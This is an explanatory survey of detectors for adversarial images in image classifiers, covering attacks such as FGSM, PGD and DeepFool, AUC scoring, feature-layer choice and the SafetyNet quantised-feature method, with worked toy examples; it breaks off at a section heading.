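# Detecting adversarial images from deep and quantised network features, compared with density- and dimension-based detectors

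## What an adversarial-image detector is and how it is scored

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that an image classifier mislabels it. People often don't notice the change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing that neural networks have this weakness. An adversarial-image detector is a separate model that labels each incoming picture clean or adversarial so that the system can reject the adversarial ones. It leaves the classifier it protects, called the base classifier, unchanged.

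Many detectors use the numbers that the base classifier computes when it assigns a label to an image.

### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of learned weights, adds a constant to each result and passes the sums through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The layer's outputs are called its activations.

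Take a grey picture of four pixels with brightness 0.6 and 0.5 in the top row, 0.5 and 0.4 in the bottom row, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A toy network has to decide whether the light falls "from above" or "from elsewhere". Its first layer has three units:

- unit 1 subtracts the bottom row from the top row: 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2
- unit 2 subtracts the right column from the left column: 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2
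- unit 3 subtracts the top row from the bottom row: −0.2, which the ReLU turns into 0

The activations of the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores, are therefore (0.2, 0.2, 0). The final layer turns them into one raw score per class, called a logit. Here the logit for "above" is five times unit 1, or 1.0, and the logit for "elsewhere" is four times the sum of units 2 and 3, or 0.8. The softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. "Above" has the higher probability, 55%, so the network predicts that class.

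Real networks differ mainly in size. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) attacked medical-image classifiers. These classifiers take colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers, and have a layer of 128 units just before the logits.

### Perturbation budgets

Croce and Hein (2020) give the usual formal definition of an adversarial image in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Given an image *x* that the classifier labels correctly, a second image *z* is adversarial if it is a valid image, the classifier gives it a different label, and its distance from *x* is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that classifiers mislabel adversarial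 images far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change.

Researchers usually measure the change to an image with one of two distances. L-infinity (L∞) is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit of ε on L∞ lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. L2 is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, so a limit on L2 lets the attacker change some pixels more by changing others less.

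Budgets are often written as fractions with a denominator of 255 because digital images usually store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. A change of 1/255 is one step, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that a classifier should not respond to smaller changes. A change of 8/255 is eight steps, or about 3% of the full range.

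On the toy picture, the most damaging change darkens the top row and brightens the bottom row, each pixel by the full budget:

| | Clean | L∞ budget 1/255 | L∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.600, 0.500 | 0.596, 0.496 | 0.569, 0.469 |
| Bottom row | 0.500, 0.400 | 0.504, 0.404 | 0.531, 0.431 |
| Penultimate activations | 0.200, 0.200, 0 | 0.184, 0.200, 0 | 0.075, 0.200, 0 |
| Logits (above, elsewhere) | 1.00, 0.80 | 0.92, 0.80 | 0.37, 0.80 |
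| Probability of "above" | 55% | 53% | 39% |

One step is too small to flip the label, but eight steps flip it. The toy flips only because its two logits started close together. In a real network, small changes to many pixels add up. Goodfellow and colleagues show that for a linear unit with *n* inputs and average weight size *m*, an L∞ change of ε can move the output by ε × *m* × *n*, so the shift grows with the number of inputs while the change to each pixel stays the same.

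L2 and L∞ budgets are hard to compare at a glance. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values per picture. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7, which is about 3.5 times the L2 budget of 0.5 that the RobustBench leaderboard uses for CIFAR-10.

### The attacks

Six attacks recur in the detection literature.

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, computes how the classifier's loss (its measure of error) changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, which is what the table above does.
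- BIM, the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues, repeats the FGSM step at a smaller size and clips the picture back inside the budget each time.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), runs the same kind of loop from a random starting point inside the budget.
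- CW, the attack of Carlini and Wagner, minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that disappears once the wrong class leads by a margin the attacker has chosen.
- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looks for the smallest L2 change that flips the label by stepping repeatedly towards the nearest class boundary, as if that boundary were flat.
- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, runs four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a further gradient-based attack named FAB, and Square Attack, which only queries the classifier and needs no gradients.

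These attacks move a picture different distances past the decision boundary. DeepFool stops just past it, and on the networks Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested, its changes were typically a fifth the size of FGSM's or smaller. CW with a large margin pushes the picture far into the wrong class. A detector trained on one attack may therefore receive quite different activations from another.

The base classifier matters as much as the attack. Ma and colleagues found that BIM, PGD and CW at 1/255 cut the accuracy of three medical classifiers from 88–94% to below 0.5%. On a two-class chest X-ray task, PGD needed only 0.3/255 to bring accuracy below 1%. That is less than one brightness step, so an ordinary 8-bit file could not store the change, and the attacker would have to feed decimal values directly into the network.

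### Why detect, when one can retrain?

The main alternative to detection is adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial images. Mądry and colleagues formulate it as a two-level problem. The inner level searches for the change within the budget that raises the loss most, and the outer level adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the resulting images. Their best CIFAR-10 network in 2017 classified only 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack.

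That figure is out of date. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy on clean images is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Across the 98 adversarially trained models in that category, clean accuracy is on average 12 points lower than that of the best ordinary model, and 7.6 points lower when each model is compared with an ordinary network of the same or a closely related design.

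In principle, a detector leaves the base classifier's weights and accuracy unchanged. It also suits an owner who cannot retrain a deployed network. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) add that adversarial training requires knowing the attacks in advance, and that a detector may be worth having even alongside a robust classifier. The first point is a weak argument for detectors trained on adversarial images, which also require knowing the attacks in advance.

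The benefit is also smaller than it looks. A detector that wrongly refuses 5% of clean pictures leaves 5% of honest users without an answer, which is close to the 5.9-point gap in clean accuracy between the most robust CIFAR-10 model and the best ordinary one. A refusal is still a drawback, though usually a smaller one than a wrong label, because someone can check the picture by hand.

### From activations to a rejection

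Building a detector of this kind goes roughly as follows, with Ma and colleagues' experiment as the example.

1. Train the base classifier and freeze it.
2. Take pictures it has not trained on and classifies correctly, and attack them. Ma and colleagues used FGSM, BIM, PGD and CW.
3. Run the clean and the attacked pictures through the frozen classifier and record activations.
4. Train the detector to tell the two groups apart on one part of the pictures, and test it on the rest. For the retinal photographs the split was 8,515 to 2,129.

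The base classifier processes a new picture, the detector turns the recorded activations into a suspicion score, and the system rejects the picture if the score passes a threshold. A detector that reads activations can act only after the classifier has run, so the system rejects a picture by withholding its label. This differs slightly from the diagram by Aldahdooh and colleagues, which shows the detector as a gate in front of the classifier.

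The methods differ at step 3. One approach gives the detector the activations themselves, either as continuous values, called deep features (DFeat), or rounded to a few levels, called quantised features (QFeat), as in the 2017 detector SafetyNet. Rounding can erase the difference between clean and adversarial activations. In the toy network, the clean activations are (0.2, 0.2, 0) and the adversarial ones are (0.075, 0.2, 0). If every positive value counts as "on", both pictures produce the activation code on-on-off. If only values above 0.1 count as "on", the adversarial picture's code changes to off-on-off.

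The other route first reduces the activations to a score and then classifies the score. Kernel density (KD) measures how closely training pictures of the predicted class surround the new picture. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the picture lies from its class average, allowing for normal variation. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, DFeat gives the classifier all 128 activations from one layer, KD reduces the same layer to one number, and LID produces one number per layer. The scores are based on a guess about what makes adversarial images odd, whereas a detector given raw activations has to learn this from examples.

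### Scoring a detector

Once the threshold is set, two rates describe the detector's performance. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

The AUC (area under the curve) does away with the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose three clean pictures score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three adversarial ones score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. There are nine clean–adversarial pairs. The picture at 0.4 beats two of the clean ones and loses to 0.6. The pictures at 0.7 and 0.9 beat all three. That makes eight wins out of nine, an AUC of 89%. (A tie would count as half a win.)

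The "curve" plots detection rate against false-positive rate as the threshold moves. With the threshold at 0.65, this detector catches two of the three adversarial pictures with no false positives. To catch the third, the threshold must drop below 0.4, and the detector then also flags the clean picture scored at 0.6. The area under this stepped curve is again 8/9.

Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. An AUC far below 50% means that the detector tends to score adversarial images as cleaner than clean ones, which is what an attacker who targets the score tries to achieve.

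A detector can have a respectable AUC and still perform poorly in practice, because AUC averages over thresholds that nobody would use. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports an AUC of 79.10% for its own detector on CIFAR-10 under an attack aimed at that detector. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector catches 21.53% of the adversarial images, and at 5% it catches 38.83%. The low false-positive rates are the ones that matter in practice. If ten images in 10,000 are adversarial, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate wrongly rejects about 500 clean images and catches at most ten adversarial ones.

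The detection rate also depends on which pictures are counted. Kurakin and colleagues call an attack's output an adversarial image even if the attack fails. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only successful attacks, which is sounder because a picture that the classifier still labels correctly is harmless. This can exclude many pictures. For example, Ma and colleagues' skin-lesion classifier still labelled 30% of the pictures correctly after an FGSM attack at 1/255.

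### What the attacker knows

An unaware attacker targets only the base classifier. An informed attacker knows that a detector is present and tries to evade it too, typically by adding the detector's score to the attack's objective, so that the search favours images that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. Aldahdooh and colleagues divide informed attackers by how much they know about the detector. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the type of detector and the features it uses, and has to build a substitute for the rest. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the detector's design, training data and output.

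A "white-box" attacker normally has full access to the *base classifier*, including its weights and gradients, but may or may not know about the detector. Ma and colleagues report AUCs above 98% for deep features against white-box attacks on medical images. All four attacks in that experiment targeted only the classifier, so the figure applies to attackers unaware of the detector, and attackers who know about it are a much harder test.

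## Extracting deep features and choosing the layer

A detector needs the same number of inputs for every image. The activations of a fully connected layer, such as the 128 units Ma and colleagues recorded in their medical classifiers, already form a list and can go straight to the detector. Most layers of an image classifier are convolutional, and their output is larger and has a spatial layout.

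### Turning a layer's output into a list

A convolutional layer slides many small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a channel, a grid with one activation per position. A layer with 512 channels on a 7 × 7 grid has 25,088 activations, which is a lot for a detector that may have only a few thousand training pictures.

Global average pooling replaces each channel's grid with its mean, leaving 512 numbers. This discards position and can also erase evidence of the attack. Suppose one channel has the activations 0.8, 0, 0, 0 on a clean picture and 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0 on the attacked copy. Both average 0.2, so the change disappears. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value, would give 0.8 and 0.4, but it misses any change that leaves the maximum the same. A builder can keep the layout by skipping pooling and training a small convolutional network on the grids.

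Vision transformers (ViTs) cut the picture into patches and pass one list of numbers per patch, called a token, through a series of blocks. An extra class token collects the information the final layer uses for its prediction. ViT-B/16, a common model with 16-pixel patches, has 197 tokens of 768 numbers each, or about 151,000 numbers after every block. *Protego* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the output token that the classifier uses for its prediction. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) divides each block's output into six chunks and condenses each chunk into a shorter list.

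Units also differ in scale. If one unit normally ranges from 0 to 20 and another from 0 to 0.5, a shift of 0.3 is trivial in the first and large in the second, but plain Euclidean distance counts both equally. The usual remedy is to subtract each unit's mean and divide by its standard deviation, both computed from the training pictures. Rescaling each picture's list of activations to length 1 is riskier because it makes (0.2, 0.2, 0) and (0.4, 0.4, 0) identical, so the detector loses the evidence that an attack has inflated every activation.

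A detection system can concatenate the feature vectors from several layers, compute one score per layer, or use a separately trained detector for each layer. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) uses the last approach and combines the decisions of detectors on all the hidden layers. Its average accuracy across four attacks was 92.74% on one dataset and 90.53% on another.

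### The detector subnetwork of 2017

The detector in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) is a small convolutional network that branches off the base classifier at a chosen layer. It takes that layer's continuous activations with their grid intact, rather than pooled into a list, and outputs the probability that the image is adversarial. Metzen and colleagues froze the base classifier and trained the detector on equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

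On CIFAR-10, the base classifier was a 32-layer residual network, in which each block adds its output to its input. It labelled 91.3% of clean test images correctly. The detector trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on 45,000 images and their attacked copies. It used up to two max-pooling layers to shrink the feature grid, and fewer when it branched off from a late layer of the classifier, where the grid was already small.

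The attacks used L∞ budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. On test sets that were half clean and half attacked, the detector was more than 80% accurate for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate for attacks that pushed it below 10%. At 90% accuracy with evenly split errors, the detector rejects one clean image in ten. These tests also counted failed attacks as adversarial.

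The detector worked best on FGSM and BIM when attached to a middle layer, and on DeepFool when attached to a later one. Metzen and colleagues explain that features in the middle layer are already fairly abstract but still have full spatial resolution.

Detectors trained on BIM also caught FGSM, but those trained on FGSM did worse on BIM. Detectors generalised better from small perturbation budgets to large ones than from large to small. Detectors trained on DeepFool transferred poorly to the other attacks on CIFAR-10 but well on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, so there is no safe rule about which attack to train on.

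The ImageNet experiment shows that chance-level accuracy at a layer is weak evidence that the layer is useless. A detector attached late in the VGG16 network reached at least 85% accuracy in every setting except an L2 version of BIM at its smallest perturbation budget, where it did no better than guessing. But a detector trained on the same attack at three times that budget was 78% accurate when tested at the smallest one. The activations therefore held enough information to detect the attack, but training at the smallest budget had not produced a detector that used it.

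These are old results against fairly weak attacks. Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reproduced 99% detection on simple attacks, but against a stronger attack, its best version of this detector caught only 81% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 28% of clean ones.

### Why late features can give an attack away

*Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation, based on the last layer's weights, for why a change too small for people to notice would leave a regular trace in the activations.

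Take a classifier with two classes, 0 and 1. Let z_i be the activation of unit i in the penultimate layer, and let w_i0 and w_i1 be the weights that connect it to the two logits. Let p0 and p1 be the predicted probabilities. The attacker wants to turn a picture of class 0 into class 1, and so lowers the cross-entropy loss for class 1, which is −log p1. The derivation has three steps:

1. The loss changes with each logit at the rate of the predicted probability minus the desired one. That is p0 − 0 for class 0 and p1 − 1 for class 1.
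2. A change in z_i moves logit 0 by w_i0 and logit 1 by w_i1. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss at z_i is p0 × w_i0 + (p1 − 1) × w_i1.
3. The two probabilities add up to 1, so p0 = 1 − p1, and the gradient becomes (1 − p1)(w_i0 − w_i1).

The first factor is always positive, and the second is the difference between two fixed weights. The gradient at each unit therefore keeps the same sign throughout the attack, and only its size changes.

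In the toy network from the previous section, class 0 is "above" and class 1 is "elsewhere". Unit 1 has weights 5 and 0, and units 2 and 3 each have weights 0 and 4, so the differences w_i0 − w_i1 are 5, −4 and −4.

| Probability of "elsewhere" (p1) | Gradient at unit 1 | Gradient at unit 2 | Gradient at unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (clean picture) | +2.75 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| 61% (after the 8/255 attack) | +1.97 | −1.58 | −1.58 |
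| 99% (a much stronger attack) | +0.05 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

An attacker who could set the activations directly would lower unit 1 and raise units 2 and 3 at every step. Yao and colleagues conclude that attacks are easy to detect because they push features steadily in one direction until the features become outliers.

The algebra is right, but it doesn't show how an attack will move the features, because the attacker changes pixels and the earlier layers determine how those changes affect the features. In the toy network, the 8/255 attack moved the activations from (0.2, 0.2, 0) to (0.075, 0.2, 0). Going by the gradient, unit 1 should have fallen and units 2 and 3 should have risen, but only unit 1 changed. Unit 2 subtracts right from left, so the effects of darkening the top row and brightening the bottom row cancelled out. Unit 3's sum rose from −0.2 to −0.075 but stayed below zero, so the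 ReLU kept its output at 0.

A small step against the gradient guarantees only that the sum of each unit's movement multiplied by its gradient is negative. With two classes, this sum just tracks the gap between the two logits, which every successful attack changes by definition. Clean images of class 1 also lie in this direction from class 0, so the derivation doesn't show that an attacked image lands anywhere unusual.

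Overshoot could carry an adversarial image's features somewhere unusual. FGSM, BIM and PGD use only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so the shrinking factor 1 − p1 doesn't slow them down, and the iterative ones can keep changing the image long after its label has flipped. DeepFool stops at the boundary, which fits the finding of Metzen and colleagues that it was among the hardest attacks to detect.

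The remaining evidence for this explanation comes from experiments. On a two-class retinal classifier, Yao and colleagues found that the activations of units with a larger w_i1 − w_i0 did increase more under attack, and that the pattern of changes was similar across attacks and across BIM steps. When they used BIM to push average activations as high or as low as possible, the features of medical images moved much further than those of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet images. The explanation may therefore hold better for classifiers of medical images than for classifiers of ordinary photographs.

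It also weakens as the number of classes grows. The gradient for an attack aimed at class c becomes the sum of p_k(w_ik − w_ic) over all other classes k. For example, if a unit has weights 2, 1 and 0 for classes A, B and C, and the attack is aimed at B, the gradient is p_A − p_C, which changes sign if p_C exceeds p_A. The sign is certain only if the unit's weight for the target class is its largest or smallest. If weights were random, that would be true of about two units in ten on CIFAR-10 and two in a thousand on the full ImageNet. Yao and colleagues checked the prediction on CIFAR-10 only for units with the largest weight for the target.

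### Which layers change most

The penultimate layer may not be the best one for a detector, although it is convenient for algebra. Recent work has traced how the effect of an attack grows through a network.

*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) compared 500 clean ImageNet pictures with attacked copies in all 12 layers of ViT-B, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In layers 0 to 2, 80% to 100% of the attacked copies' patch tokens had a similarity of at least 0.8 to their clean versions. The two versions became less similar in layers 3 to 8. In layers 9 to 11, the class token's similarity to the clean picture dropped sharply, and its similarity to the picture the attacker wanted to imitate rose.

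The change in the late layers is partly built into the attack, which searches for a picture whose final class token matches that of a chosen target picture, so those layers were bound to change. The finding that the early layers barely change is more informative. It is also informative that, in the late layers, the outputs of the attention step diverged strongly from the clean version, while the running total that each block adds to stayed closer to it. Two people who both "use layer 10" may therefore record quite different features, depending on which of these they save.

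Choosing a layer by such comparisons also requires the clean original, which a deployed detector does not have. It receives one image and has to judge it against what is normal. An attack that copies the target's features well can change the last layer more than any other and still leave it looking normal for the target class. The mismatch between early features, which still resemble the original, and late ones, which resemble the target, may then be a better clue than any single layer.

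Yun and colleagues build a detector on this idea. They train small networks on clean pictures to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last layer. They treat a picture as suspicious when the reconstruction errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. A second score measures how unstable the prediction is when the picture changes slightly, and the detector combines both scores.

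They also measured where attacks grow, using four networks on each of three datasets. For each stage, they divided the average squared change per unit after the stage by the average before it. They then compared this growth with what harmless changes such as cropping, flipping or random noise normally produce. It was larger somewhere in the network for 87.51% of attacked pictures and 3.57% of harmlessly altered ones. On average, the largest jump made up 70% of the total growth.

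The place where the largest jump occurred most often varied a good deal:

| Dataset | ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | VGG-11 and VGG-13 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | penultimate layer to logits | penultimate layer to logits |
| CIFAR-100 | third to fourth residual stage | fourth to fifth convolutional stage |
| ImageNet | third to fourth residual stage | input to first convolutional stage |

Choosing late layers seems reasonable on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet the VGG networks amplify the attack most at the first stage. No fixed layer number therefore suits every network. Because growth is a ratio, a large increase at the first stage doesn't mean that later layers contain no information about the attack.

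The choice of starting layer matters less when the scores use many layers. When Yun and colleagues made both of their scores start from the same layer, either the 1st or the 30th, the average AUC fell by 0.83 to 1.33 points compared with the best separate choices. The largest loss on a single attack was 3.55 points.

Wu and colleagues train a single linear layer on the ViT encoder's output and report AUCs above 95% for six attacks on ImageNet pictures. If a linear layer is enough, a flat boundary must nearly separate the clean and attacked features in that output. But three of the attacks used a perturbation budget of 0.0625 (about 16/255), twice the usual size, which makes detection easier.

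### What changing the layers did to one score

Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2022) ran the most direct test of layer choice in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*. They used LID (how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance) as the score throughout and changed only the layers that supplied the features. The base classifier was a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10. The first setting used the outputs of the network's three large convolutional blocks, following the code of a 2021 paper by Yang and colleagues. The second used 13 ReLU outputs, the last one from each smaller residual block.

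| Attack | LID on 3 block outputs, AUC | LID on 13 ReLU outputs, AUC | LID as Yang and colleagues published it, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.29% | 99.81% | 93.60% |
| BIM | 77.79% | 95.73% | 95.20% |
| PGD | 73.79% | 93.02% | 93.19% |
| CW | 81.20% | 98.81% | 94.32% |

The gains between the first two columns range from 9.5 to 19.2 points, larger than many of the differences that papers cite as proof that one detection method beats another. A LID baseline may therefore perform poorly just because its layers were badly chosen.

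The last column gives the originally published figures, which Lorenz and colleagues quote alongside their own. Their rerun falls well short of these on BIM, PGD and CW. Compared with the published figures, the new layers add 6.2 points on FGSM and 4.5 on CW, but little or nothing on BIM or PGD. Either the rerun differs from the original in some way besides the layers, or the original used different layers from those that Lorenz and colleagues inferred. The layer effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

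The choice of test pictures adds more uncertainty. In a separate comparison, again using LID on the 13 ReLU outputs, Lorenz and colleagues averaged results over three random draws of test pictures and got 99.1% on PGD and 91.2% on CW, compared with 93.02% and 98.81% in the table. The variance on CW was 63.6, a standard deviation of about 8 points, so differences of a few points in this setup mean little.

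The experiment also changed two things at once, because the second setting uses more layers and takes their outputs after the ReLU. Of the 13 layers, the last ones ranked as most useful to a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees), though the third layer also mattered for FGSM. Someone building a detector can reasonably start with the ReLU output of every block and drop only the layers that don't help on a validation set.

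### A detector fits one network

All these detectors depend on the base classifier's features. If the owner replaces the classifier, the layers may have different sizes. Even if the sizes match, unit 17 in the new network has no particular relation to unit 17 in the old one.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, try to carry a trained detector over to a new network. Their method works as follows:

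1. Take the output of four stages of the old network, pool each one, and map it to a list of 128 numbers with a small learned layer.
2. Train a graph network on the four lists. It links lists according to their cosine similarity, mixes information between linked lists, and outputs a suspicion score.
3. Freeze the graph network. Train new mapping layers that turn four stages of the new network into lists of 128 numbers.
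4. Run each picture through the old network as well, and let a further small network use the old lists to correct the new ones. The correction can shift each number by at most 0.1.

They tested three moves between networks: ResNet18 to ResNet34, ResNet34 to ResNet18, and ResNet18 to MobileNetV2, a lighter network of a different family. The datasets were CIFAR-10, STL-10 (a set with few labelled photographs) and SVHN (house numbers). They trained the detectors and selected the best version using attacks on the classifier alone, but every final test used attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector, so they report no results against an attacker unaware of the detector. The scores are therefore not comparable with the others in this section, although the ranking of the methods is still informative.

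| Detector on the new network | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Old detector without adaptation | 29.9% |
| Old graph network, new mapping layers, no correction | 81.9% |
| New detector trained from scratch | 84.0% |
| Full GraphRectify | 87.7% |

Reusing the old detector without adaptation does not work. This is partly due to the experiment's design, because the mapping layers kept random starting values wherever the layer sizes differed. But the detector also did worse than guessing when moved from ResNet18 to ResNet34, with an AUC of 44.4%.

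In the middle rows, reusing the old graph network without the correction step was worse than training from scratch. Reuse helps only when the old network also processes every picture, so the advantage may come from having a second network's features rather than from the reused detector. A detector trained from scratch with access to both networks would settle this, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far didn't include one.

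Their from-scratch detector was also trained only briefly. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, training lasted five epochs of at most 20 batches each, or at most 100 updates. The transferred detector had the same limit, but its graph network was already trained. The 3.7-point gap might shrink with longer training.

The gains varied with the task. The move to MobileNetV2 benefited most, with 85.0% against 78.1% from scratch. With only 1% of the new network's training data, starting from scratch was better on average (78.9% against 76.4%) and far better on STL-10 (72.7% against 56.4%). This weakens the method's main appeal, which is to save data. The method also duplicates computation, since the owner has to keep running the old network alongside its replacement.

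A detector that needs no adversarial images may be simpler to refit. Yun and colleagues' method requires only clean images for each new classifier, and they applied it to ViT-B/16 as well as convolutional networks. For the ViT, it needed 80 reconstruction networks, which together have about a third as many parameters as the classifier.

A change in the images can raise a detector's false-positive rate even when the network stays the same. Yun and colleagues set a threshold to flag 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images, but it flagged 78.78% of them once they were pixelated. Resetting the threshold on pixelated clean images lowered the rate to 4.88%.

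## Quantising the activations: SafetyNet

*SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) rounds the base classifier's activations to a few levels before passing them to a detector. The method is based on the hypothesis that attacks succeed by making the late ReLUs switch on and off in patterns that natural images don't produce. The final layer learned only from natural images, so its label is unreliable for those patterns.

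If the hypothesis is right, a detector that has learned the usual patterns should catch even attacks that weren't in its training data, because they too must produce unfamiliar patterns. The hypothesis would also explain why adversarial images made for one network often fool another. Lu and colleagues suggest that an image that produces unfamiliar patterns in one network tends to do so in others.

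### From activations to codes

For each unit in a chosen late layer, SafetyNet compares the activation with one or more thresholds and keeps only the level it falls in. One threshold gives a binary code, with two levels per unit. Three thresholds give a quaternary code, with four. Take a layer of four units:

| Activation | Threshold 1 | Thresholds 0.2, 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
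| 2.1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5.0 | 1 | 3 |

The activation code is 0011 with one threshold and 0123 with three. The binary code assigns 2.1 and 5.0 the same digit, while the quaternary code assigns a different digit to each of the four activations.

The detector then needs a distance between codes. For binary codes, the squared Euclidean distance equals the Hamming distance, which is the number of places in which the codes differ. For quaternary codes, the distance depends on how the builder writes the levels. If the levels are whole numbers from 0 to 3, a unit that jumps from 0 to 3 adds 9 to the squared distance, as much as nine units that each move by one level. If they are pairs of bits (00, 01, 10, 11), levels 1 and 2 differ in both bits although they are neighbours, while levels 0 and 2 differ in only one. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the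 Lens of Formal Methods)*, note that the Hamming distance loses its physical meaning once a unit takes more than one bit. Writing the levels as 000, 001, 011 and 111 solves this, because the number of differing bits then equals the number of levels moved.

Lu and colleagues don't say how they represented the levels or what thresholds they used, so anyone rebuilding SafetyNet has to choose both.

### Comparing codes with an RBF-SVM

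SafetyNet's downstream classifier is an RBF-SVM, which compares a new code **c** with codes it has stored from training. Its score is

f(**c**) = Σ α_i y_i exp(−‖**c** − **c**_i‖² / 2σ²) + b

Here **c**_i is a stored code, y_i is +1 if that code came from an adversarial picture and −1 if it came from a clean one, and the weight α_i and constant b are learned. The width σ sets how quickly a stored code's influence falls with distance. The detector classifies a picture as adversarial if f is positive and clean if f is negative.

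With σ = 1, a stored binary code that differs from the new one in 1 place contributes 0.61 times its weight, falling to 0.14 times at 4 places and 0.00005 times at 20. Suppose the detector has stored the clean code 0011 and the adversarial code 1100, both with weight 1, and b is zero. The new code 0111 differs from the clean code in one place and from the adversarial code in three, so f = 0.22 − 0.61 = −0.38, and the detector accepts the picture. Only stored codes nearly identical to the new one have much effect on the decision.

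Lu and colleagues chose this design to make the detector hard to attack. With a small σ, the score is almost flat except very near a stored code, so an attacker who follows its slope gets little guidance.

Strict matching is impractical for long codes, though. The fc7 layer of VGG19, which SafetyNet reads on ImageNet, has 4,096 units. If the codes of two clean pictures typically differed in 200 places, σ = 1 would give a factor of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Every stored code would then contribute practically nothing, f would equal b for almost any new picture, and the detector would give them all the same verdict. Setting σ = 10 would raise the factor to 0.37, but flipping one more unit would change it by only 0.5%, so the detector would be making a soft comparison with many neighbours rather than looking for a match. Lu and colleagues don't give their σ, so it isn't clear how strict their matching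 is.

### Results against unaware attackers

The main tests used a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and VGG19 on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The attacks were FGSM, DeepFool and two versions of BIM, one with an L∞ limit and the other with an L2 limit. All of them targeted only the classifier, which Lu and colleagues call a type I attack.

On CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues compared SafetyNet with the detector subnetwork of Metzen and colleagues, which reads continuous activations. The two performed about equally well when each was tested on the attack it had been trained on, so rounding the activations did little harm to detection of these attacks. When both were trained on the L∞ attack and tested on the others, SafetyNet performed better. It also lost relatively little accuracy on new attacks on ImageNet, where Lu and colleagues had no subnetwork results for comparison. They report all of these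 results only as plots, so the size of SafetyNet's advantage is hard to state.

Lu and colleagues believe SafetyNet transfers better because rounding removes subtle but irrelevant details that would distract the classifier. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the two detectors differ in their classifier as well as their features. An RBF-SVM on the continuous activations would have separated the two effects, but they don't report one. Ma and colleagues at least test QFeat and DFeat on the same medical images.

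DeepFool was the hardest attack to detect, because the wrong class wins by only a small margin and the activations stay fairly normal. The attack is easier when there are more classes, probably because it can exploit local classification errors without producing unusual activations. It became much weaker when Lu and colleagues required the new label to fall outside the image's original top five classes.

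In the supplement, Lu and colleagues add a second check for such low-confidence pictures. It divides the second-highest class probability by the highest. A picture with 60% for "dog" and 15% for "cat" has a ratio of 0.25. The system rejects pictures with a ratio above 0.25 on CIFAR-10 or above 0.5 on ImageNet. The toy network's clean picture, at 55% to 45%, has a ratio of 0.82, so the system would reject it under either limit.

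The check rejects 7.22% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 10.98% of clean ImageNet images. Lu and colleagues call this a small amount, but it is large when most inputs are clean, and the detector's own false positives add to it.

### SceneProof, a test with published numbers

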